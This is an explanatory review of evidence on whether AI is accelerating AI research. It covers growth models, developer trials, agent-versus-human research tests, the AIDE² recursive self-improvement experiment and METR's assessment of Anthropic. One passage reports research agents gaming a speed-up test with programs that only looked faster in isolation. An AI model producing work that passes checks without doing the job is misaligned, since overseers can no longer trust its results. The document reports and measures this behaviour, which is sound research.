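The slow company in Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment is one of three that they compare, all with the same total amount of computing.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | none better than today's median | today's mix | all world-class |
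| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

The automated company represents AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people and so do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore one advantage of the extra time, that the company could train a single model for years.

They guess that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match what the slow company achieved. The automated company has a similar advantage in labour over the normal one, so they expect its algorithmic progress to be at least 10 times faster, with a best guess of 20 times. Because larger teams are less efficient, they count a 50-fold increase in staff as worth about as much as the fivefold difference between the slow and normal companies.

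Their best guess implies that ρ is close to 0. With a labour share of 0.5, a 20-fold speed-up takes 400 times as much labour if ρ is 0 and about 100,000 times as much if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is −0.4, no amount of labour is enough.

The most serious answer is that reducing an input can lower output much more than increasing it raises output. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, which would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. Likewise, if ρ is −0.5 in the production function, cutting research labour to a hundredth makes research about 30 times slower, while a hundredfold increase makes it only 3.3 times faster.

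They doubt that AI research happens to be near such a turning point. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. If research worked only within a narrow range of labour-to-compute ratios, that much growth should have made one of the inputs nearly useless. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and whose researchers are all of median ability. These aliens could doubt, for the same reasons we do, that faster researchers would help, and they would be wrong.

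The history is less convincing if progress depends on the number of frontier-sized experiments, which has changed much less than total compute because the largest models grew too. Companies also know more about their position than the thought experiment allows. In the slow company, most chips would have no worthwhile experiments to run, so the company would have no reason to buy more. OpenAI, by contrast, was willing to spend billions of dollars on research compute beyond its final training runs. This suggests that compute is already scarcer relative to labour than it would be for the aliens, although it doesn't show how much more labour a company could use.

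### Measuring the cap

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the existing data are too unreliable to settle such questions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments. Because this would be expensive, they also propose using AI labour in place of people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

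The survey would help estimate the labour share, but it could hardly reveal a cap. With a labour share of 0.5, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% if ρ is −1 and by 41% if ρ is 0, and no manager could estimate the gain accurately enough to tell these apart. A hundredfold increase in labour would raise effort 2-fold in the first case and 10-fold in the second. A company could not hire that many people for a test, but it could give a small team that much AI labour. While AI can do only some of the research, however, a small gain could result either from a cap or from the team waiting for people to finish the rest.

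## Controlled tests of AI doing research work

The feedback loop starts with AI making research work faster. Experimenters can measure this by having people do similar work with and without AI, or by giving AI agents the same problems as human researchers. It is much harder to test whether better AI then speeds up the next improvement, and few experimenters have tried.

### Trials with software developers

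The best-known trial found that AI slowed developers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks from their own projects, averaging two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because developers had described the tasks beforehand, they couldn't look more productive just by writing longer code or splitting a task into smaller ones.

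Tasks took developers 19% longer when they could use AI, which means they worked at 0.84 times their usual speed. Before the trial, they expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had saved them 20%, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% time saving and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they may have needed less help than most programmers. The gap between how fast developers felt they worked and how fast they actually worked matters more now, because staff surveys at AI companies also rely on people's estimates of their own speed-up.

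METR, which had run the first trial, started another in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had been in the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

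METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

Suppose a developer has one task that AI cuts from 20 hours to two, and nine others that take two hours each with or without AI. AI shortens the whole list from 38 hours to 20, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If the developer leaves the first task out of the trial, the trial will show no speed-up.

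Lower pay may have made this worse, since METR offered $50 an hour, down from $150. Some developers also ran agents in the background while working on something else, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The data give some indication of how much the missing tasks matter. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Including more such tasks would raise the average only moderately. But AI would probably have saved even more time on the tasks that developers withheld rather than risk doing by hand.

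One way to avoid the problem is to give everyone fixed tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this with a routine part of research, rerunning the code behind published papers to see whether it gives the same results. Five people worked on 20 machine learning and social science papers, in 25 sessions with an AI agent and 25 without. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long. The real difference is probably larger, because five of the sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit.

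In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent needed no help once it had started, so a researcher could have done something else in the meantime. Session length doesn't account for that free time. However, the five participants were also authors of the study, and nobody checked whether the reproduced results were correct.

### Agents against human researchers

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in tests from 2024 and 2025, agents working alone tended to beat human experts at AI research tasks when time was short but fall behind when there was plenty of it.

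Results from 2026 vary a lot between tasks. Clark's *Automating AI Research* collects the first two comparisons in this table, and the last comes from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Task | Human result | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning small language models (average test score, April 2026) | 51% | 28% |
| Making a small training program run faster (April 2026) | 4x in 4 to 8 hours | 52x |
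| Training a small language model in fewer steps (August 2026) | 2,600 steps | 2,726 steps |

These tests don't compare AI and people on equal terms. The human score for fine-tuning comes from models that AI companies polished for release, while the agents worked under a time limit. The human figure for speeding up the program covers only a few hours of work, so the 52x result doesn't mean AI is 13 times as good as people at that task. The 52x result does show how fast AI has improved, since Anthropic's best model reached only 2.9x on the same task in May 2025.

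The last row comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In this version, contestants reduce the number of training steps by changing only the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the network during training) and a few related settings. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 18 models on it. Anthropic's Fable 5 started from 3,290 steps and closed 82% of the gap to the human record in just under nine days, with about half of that gain in the first 24 hours.

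Three months earlier, agents had briefly been ahead of the human record. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and got down to 2,930 steps, when the human record was 2,990. By August the human record was 2,600.

In July 2026, METR (2026) introduced the "expenditure horizon" to compare agents with people on cost. It is roughly the amount a company can spend on an agent before human researchers become the cheaper way to make progress. METR gave six models a highly optimised version of the speedrun and up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder reports horizons between $0 and $3,300. These figures depend on a very uncertain estimate that people cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. METR checked the models' work and found that two older models had made no real progress.

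METR also warns that people mostly publish AI's successes on problems like these. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) avoids this by giving results for every combination of agent and task. Agents designed methods for six machine learning problems, with 12 set-ups for each. They matched or beat the best human method in 10 of the 72 cases, but 8 of those 10 were on the same problem, sorting short texts by emotion. On the hardest forecasting task, the best agent's error was 35% higher than the human method's.

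All these tasks have a score that an agent can try to raise. Much research doesn't, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions from two papers that were not yet public. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

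The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In both projects the agent gave up on its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction fundamentally after that. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agent added caveats instead of redesigning the study. It finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

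Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems. Stronger models might still do better. In the August speedrun test, Fable 5 closed more than twice as much of the gap to the human record as Opus 4.8, which closed 39%.

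### An agent that rewrites another agent

The tests so far measure whether AI can do research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used AI to improve a research agent. Their system, AIDE², has an inner agent that works on research tasks by writing, testing and revising code, and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent's code. Each new version tries the same tasks with the same budget, and the system keeps it only if it scores higher on data that the inner agent can't see.

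Only the scaffolding changes while the language models inside the two agents stay the same, so any gain comes from using the models better.

Over eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Staff at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had spent two years developing an agent that scored 0.749. Two more runs of the experiment also produced improvements, but with only two and four successful rewrites.

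The starting agent always built on its best solution so far. The final version switches between five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for trying things out. One new rule for avoiding lucky results wasn't useful, because it never altered which solution the agent chose.

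An agent selected for high scores on certain tasks might be good only at those tasks, so Srikanth and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks they had not used to choose the rewrites.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 (final) | Agent developed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
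| Machine learning research code | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The improvements clearly carried over to new tasks. The final agent also beat the human-developed one by a wide margin on the programming contests. Its lead in machine learning was small enough that it could be due to chance, and the weather result comes from only three runs on one task. Most of the gains had been made by version 47.

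The agents also cheated less. In a separate test of speeding up small programs that run on AI chips, 55% of the starting agent's programs looked faster in isolation but lost most of the gain, or crashed, when a real model used them. For the final agent, the share was 32%.

But the eight-day run didn't test the feedback loop, because the same human-developed outer agent made the improvements from start to finish. For better AI to speed up its own improvement, the improved agent would have to take over the outer agent's job and do it better.

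Srikanth and colleagues tried this in an "ignition test". They used version 47 as the outer agent in three runs and the human-developed agent in three others. Both had 50 attempts to improve the same inner agent. The average final scores were 0.780 with version 47 and 0.782 with the human-developed agent. Version 47 seemed to get close to its final score in about half as many attempts, but the results varied too much between runs to tell whether either agent was better.

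The earlier system in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* had more of a feedback loop. A coding agent rewrites its own code, and the system keeps the versions that do better on programming tests. This assumes that an agent that is better at programming is also better at reprogramming itself. The ignition test is more informative because it directly measures the ability to make improvements.

### When only part of the work gets faster

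By Amdahl's law, even a very large speed-up on some research tasks can have a modest effect on a researcher's total output. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the labour speed-up is

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

When 80% of the work goes ten times faster, the whole project takes 20% + 8% = 28% of the original time, so it goes 3.6 times faster. The 20% that didn't speed up now takes over 70% of the researcher's time.

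| Share of the work that AI speeds up | If AI makes it 10 times faster | If AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 5x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 20x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 100x |

Once AI is ten times faster at most tasks, extending it to new tasks helps more than making it even faster. If AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, the overall speed-up is 3.6. Infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 5, while extending the tenfold gain to 95% of the work would raise it to 6.9.

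The same formula shows that a large speed-up on one task may speed up research as a whole only slightly. If a researcher spends a fifth of the week reproducing other people's results, the 2.11-fold speed-up that Nadgir and colleagues measured makes the whole week's work only 12% faster. Kwa (2026) similarly argues that eight times as much code at Anthropic doesn't mean eight times as much research.

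The formula underestimates the speed-up if researchers can change how they work, because it assumes that they need every task in the same proportions as before. Someone who can run experiments ten times faster might run more of them and spend less time choosing the best one in advance. If the tasks can replace each other as easily as labour and compute do in the simplest growth model, the speed-up is 10 to the power 0.8, or 6.3, instead of 3.6.

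Either way, this is a gain in labour. If experiment compute stays fixed, a 3.6-fold labour speed-up makes software progress only about twice as fast, using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour.

### When agents find only the easy improvements

A short test can also make AI look better than a longer project would. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than people can but reaches only the lower branches, so even many robots would leave the high apples unpicked.

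In their model, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

q × e^(−pP − aA) + (1 − q) × e^(−pP)

Here q is the share of improvements that agents can find. P and A are the amounts spent so far on people and agents, and p and a are the rates at which that spending yields improvements. People can find any improvement, so spending on them appears in both terms. Spending on agents reduces only the first term.

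Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements (q = 0.4). We measure spending in months of the human team's budget, and assume that people find about a tenth of the remaining improvements per month (p = 0.1) and that agents find those they can reach ten times as fast (a = 1).

At first, a dollar spent on agents brings four times as much progress as a dollar spent on people. But after 1.8 months' worth of spending, agents have found five sixths of the easy improvements, and the next dollar brings as much progress spent on people as on agents. By then, a third of all the improvements have been found, which would have taken about four months' worth of human work. People then continue at their old pace from this better starting point.

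A company that relied only on agents would never find more than 40% of the improvements. A human team with the same budget would overtake it after about five months. In the older tests, agents also beat humans when time was short but fell behind when both had longer.

The apple-picking model predicts a one-time gain from each generation of agents, while most growth models predict that better AI permanently raises the pace of progress. They differ because most growth models describe software with a single number and don't account for whether the remaining improvements are easy or hard. In the apple-picking model, one agent may achieve as much as one person in a week, but two agents won't achieve as much as two people. Cunningham and Shetty's rough estimates of what agents could add in March 2026 range from about a week to about a month of professional work.

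The speedrun offers some support. By April 2026, contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes across 77 successive records. The most important human ideas included Muon, a new optimizer that cut the time by 21% and is now used by several AI companies for much larger models. AI's improvements were small, standard code changes, such as replacing slow loops with faster library functions, which saved about 1%.

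The optimizer tests show that agents have improved a lot since then. In the model, a new agent that can find more of the improvements gives another one-time gain. If the next agent in the example could find 60% of the improvements instead of 40%, finding all the additional ones would equal about four more months of human work. New AI models come out often enough that these separate gains could look like smooth, faster progress. The model leaves out the possibility that human discoveries create new easy improvements for agents to find.

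Cunningham and Shetty add a feedback loop, in which the improvements that agents find extend the next generation's reach. Suppose 1 more centimetre of reach brings in ten more apples. If ten apples are enough to make the next robot more than 1 centimetre taller, each gain in height is larger than the last and progress continues without people; otherwise, it fades.

This resembles the condition that r must exceed 1, but it depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach. A loop could therefore accelerate for a while and then stall when few improvements are just beyond reach, even if many more lie further out. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and scaffolding, where testing an idea takes few resources, and to make slower gains in the main training of large models, where it takes many. By that reasoning, AIDE² worked on one of the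 easier parts of AI research.

### Experiments on the loop itself

The most direct experiment would be a larger ignition test. Srikanth and colleagues say that a firm conclusion would take more runs, as well as tests of each run's final agent on outside benchmarks, which they found too expensive. If the improved agent did no better as the outer agent after many runs, then its skill at research tasks would not be helping it improve research agents, and there would be no feedback loop. If it did better, there would be a loop, but a single comparison couldn't show whether the loop would fade or accelerate.

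To find out whether the feedback loop is fading or accelerating, experimenters would have to run it for several generations, with the newest agent improving the next one on the same budget each time. The loop would be fading if the percentage gain in efficiency shrank with each generation, and accelerating, at least for the moment, if it grew. A parallel series in which the original agent does all the improving would show how much of the progress came from the loop. Even if gains shrank in both series, the loop could be helping as long as they shrank more slowly with the improved agents.

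The starting point also matters. In the ignition test, both outer agents began with an inner agent that the human-developed outer agent had already improved. If the apple-picking model is right, the human-developed agent had already found many of the improvements it could find, which gave version 47 an advantage. A fairer test would begin with an inner agent that neither had worked on. Experimenters could also run the same outer agent twice in a row. The apple-picking model predicts that the second run would achieve much less than the first, while a model that represents software as a single number predicts a smaller drop.

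Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models. If reviewers began to accept the agents' papers, AI would be taking over the work that now limits the speed-up from faster engineering. If the agents' engineering kept improving but their papers kept being rejected, the speed-up would stay close to the limit set by the work humans still have to do.

A feedback loop in which AI develops new models would be much harder to test. Cunningham and Shetty's condition for explosive growth is that, with no human input, each doubling of the agents' time horizon improves their research enough to more than double the next generation's horizon. Testing this would require letting AI develop several generations of models by itself, which only a few companies could afford. A scaffolding experiment is far cheaper, but fading gains in that experiment would not rule out a strong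 feedback loop from training new models.

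## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies can observe the feedback loop at full scale, because their staff use each new model to help build the next one. But no company has an otherwise identical company without AI to compare itself with, so staff either compare their work with what they did in earlier years or guess how much they would get done without AI. Anthropic has published several figures of both kinds, and in 2026 it let METR examine some of its internal data.

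### How much code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's main codebase. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google.

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI wrote all the code but engineers spent all the time they saved checking it, the share would be 100% and the research would go no faster.

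The amount of code is more informative. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because line counts don't measure quality.

Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But without AI, Anthropic would probably have put up with the errors, so the fixes may be worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

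### From eight times the code to twice the research

Kwa argues that eight times as much code still implies that researchers at Anthropic get more than twice as much done. He assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If code and other work can replace each other as easily as labour and compute do in the simplest growth model, the labour speed-up is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

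We might expect this to depend a lot on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other work. It hardly does:

| σ | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding and much more on everything else. To produce eight times the code in that shorter time, they must code 23 times faster. When σ is high, researchers spend most of their time coding, so they need a much smaller gain in coding speed to produce the same output. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold.

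The estimate depends more on whether a line of code is still worth as much as it used to be. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa gets a labour speed-up of 2.3 to 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial with software developers, participants added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor of 1.8 lowers the speed-up to between 1.8 and 2.1. Some staff may also produce code mainly because they enjoy doing it with AI.

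But AI probably helps with more than code. If it made all other work 30% faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Kwa also gives the code figures for two earlier quarters, so we can estimate when AI began to make a difference. The table uses his basic formula for labour and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for software progress. It assumes that experiment compute stays on its old trend and that software accounts for half of overall AI progress.

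| Quarter | Code per person | Labour speed-up | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| Early 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| Spring 2026 | 8x | 2.8x | 1.8x | 1.4x |

By this estimate, AI had little effect on the overall pace in late 2025 and a moderate effect by spring 2026. That fits Anthropic's April 2026 statement, which Kwa quotes, that the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling and came mostly from engineering.

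### What staff say about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the work they did only because AI was available. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

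In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a literal 4x gain would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. He considered this very unlikely.

He also disagreed with Anthropic about how large a labour speed-up would double overall progress. He guessed about five times, while Anthropic thought it would take far more. The exponents in the table above imply about seven times. So people who accepted the survey result could still disagree about whether the company was close to doubling its progress.

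Part of the difficulty is that people can work much faster without producing much more of value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. If Anthropic's staff were describing their speed rather than the value of their work, and the same ratio applied to them, their fourfold estimate would fall to between 1.9 and 2.7, which is close to Kwa's estimate from the code figures.

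METR had already criticised the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued in the report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey of 16 staff.

METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

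It also objected that Anthropic's argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. This objection matters more for the pace of progress.

### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does. The 26% figure for August 2026 comes from this measure. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did.

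AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. If AI instantly finished the 26% of the work that it led and nothing else sped up, Amdahl's law would give a labour speed-up of only 1.35 times. Most of the gain therefore depends on how much AI helps with the work that people still lead, which the index doesn't measure. Another weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution.

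Anthropic also measured research judgement. At 129 moments picked because the human researcher had taken a wrong turn, Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the human 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The comparison shows that newer models choose better than older ones, but not that they choose better than people.

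Anthropic also had a team of agents study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. As in the controlled tests, AI did best when it had a score to improve.

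AI now writes code at Anthropic faster than people can review it, so review has become a new bottleneck. The company responded by having Claude check every proposed change, and it estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. A bottleneck one year may therefore be partly automated the next, which makes it hard to apply Amdahl's law with a fixed list of human tasks.

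### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these figures describe labour. To find out whether AI was improving faster, METR studied the abilities of Anthropic's models over time and published the results on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

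The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses overlapping test results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026 even if no single test is useful for both.

METR compared growth in the index since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
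|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Range across different ways of analysing the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times its old rate, or about two years' worth in one year. METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Other companies may also tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so including them could distort the comparison. Anthropic could also have sped up partly by catching up with competitors, which the field as a whole can't do.

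METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. This agrees with the code figures, which imply that AI had little effect on the overall pace then.

On its own, AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

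### What METR could not publish

METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other companies develop AI faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published case therefore relies mostly on benchmark scores, and readers have to trust METR's judgement about the evidence they can't see. METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

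Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and making models more capable, midway through and before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR depends on companies for access, although Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments.

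Toner and colleagues had warned that the public learns about automated AI research almost entirely from patchy information that companies release voluntarily. METR's assessment improves on a company's own claims because an outsider saw the underlying data and could report that Anthropic had removed some of it, but nobody else can repeat the analysis.

METR lists reasons why the true acceleration could differ from its estimate. It could be higher if automation is closer than it appears, or lower if factors other than AI explain more of the change or if progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. Anthropic's models also get nearly everything right on a growing number of its benchmarks, so fewer questions can reveal further improvement.

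The index covers only well-specified tasks, which can make AI look more useful than it is. METR's *Notes* describe a study of AI-written fixes for real software problems. The fixes passed the benchmark's automated tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. A constant gap like this wouldn't affect METR's comparison of growth rates, but the comparison would be biased if companies had recently got much better at training models for tasks with clear answers and made less progress on other tasks.

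### Anthropic's claim of less than a doubling

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

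METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". It would not have been surprised by a true value anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so the data were too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches it when automated research is a plausible cause and overall progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

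METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

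Public estimates of the acceleration had been rising before METR's assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more, and its documentation for a Haiku model at about 1.7. The estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included recent internal models. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

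### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong reason to give them more chips, because each researcher can test more ideas. He quotes an Anthropic researcher who was no longer short of code, only of ideas and compute.

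Suppose AI doubles research labour and the company responds by doubling experiment compute. In Greenblatt's formula, labour then accounts for 55% of the speedup in software progress and compute for 45%. If together they account for the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, labour accounts for 44% of the total acceleration and experiment compute for 36%.

This division depends on how easily Anthropic could get more chips for experiments. If each extra chip cost more than the last, the company would have bought fewer, and AI labour would account for a larger share. Tadepalli's argument is about what a sensible company would do, and Anthropic has not published figures that show what it actually did.

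The two estimates also measure different things. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips only because AI had made them more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra experiments, and METR could be right that 80% of the acceleration would disappear. But 44% is the more relevant figure for how much faster progress becomes when AI adds labour and experiment compute stays on its old trend.

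### From a doubling of progress to ten times the labour

Cotra reasons backwards from METR's estimate to the labour speed-up that must have produced it. Each step needs a further assumption.

| What speeds up | By how much | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AI progress | 2x | METR's estimate is right and AI caused nearly all of the acceleration |
| Software progress | 2x to 3x | Training compute keeps growing at its old rate and contributes up to half of overall progress |
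| Research labour, at the start | 4x to 9x | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour sped up |
| Research labour, now | about 10x | Ideas have become harder to find during the months of faster progress |

The first assumption makes a large difference. If we start from the 1.4x estimate for all developers and attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI, AI makes overall progress 1.32 times as fast. If software accounts for half of overall progress, software must improve 1.64 times as fast, which takes only 2.7 times the labour. That is close to Kwa's estimate, and we can explain it without a dramatic change in how researchers work.

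The second step depends on software's share of overall progress. If software accounts for half, software progress must become three times as fast, as before, and if it accounts for two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, but extends the range down to 2 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

In the third step, she squares the software speed-up because labour has a share of one half. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

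| Assumption about labour and experiments | Labour needed for 2x software progress | For 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of 1/2 | 4x | 9x |
| Labour share of 0.6 | 3.2x | 6.2x |
| Labour share of 1/3 | 8x | 27x |
| Labour share of 1/2, mild compute shortage (ρ = −0.2) | 4.5x | 12x |
| Labour share of 1/2, severe compute shortage (ρ = −0.5) | 5.8x | 42x |
| Experiment compute increases as much as labour | 2x | 3x |

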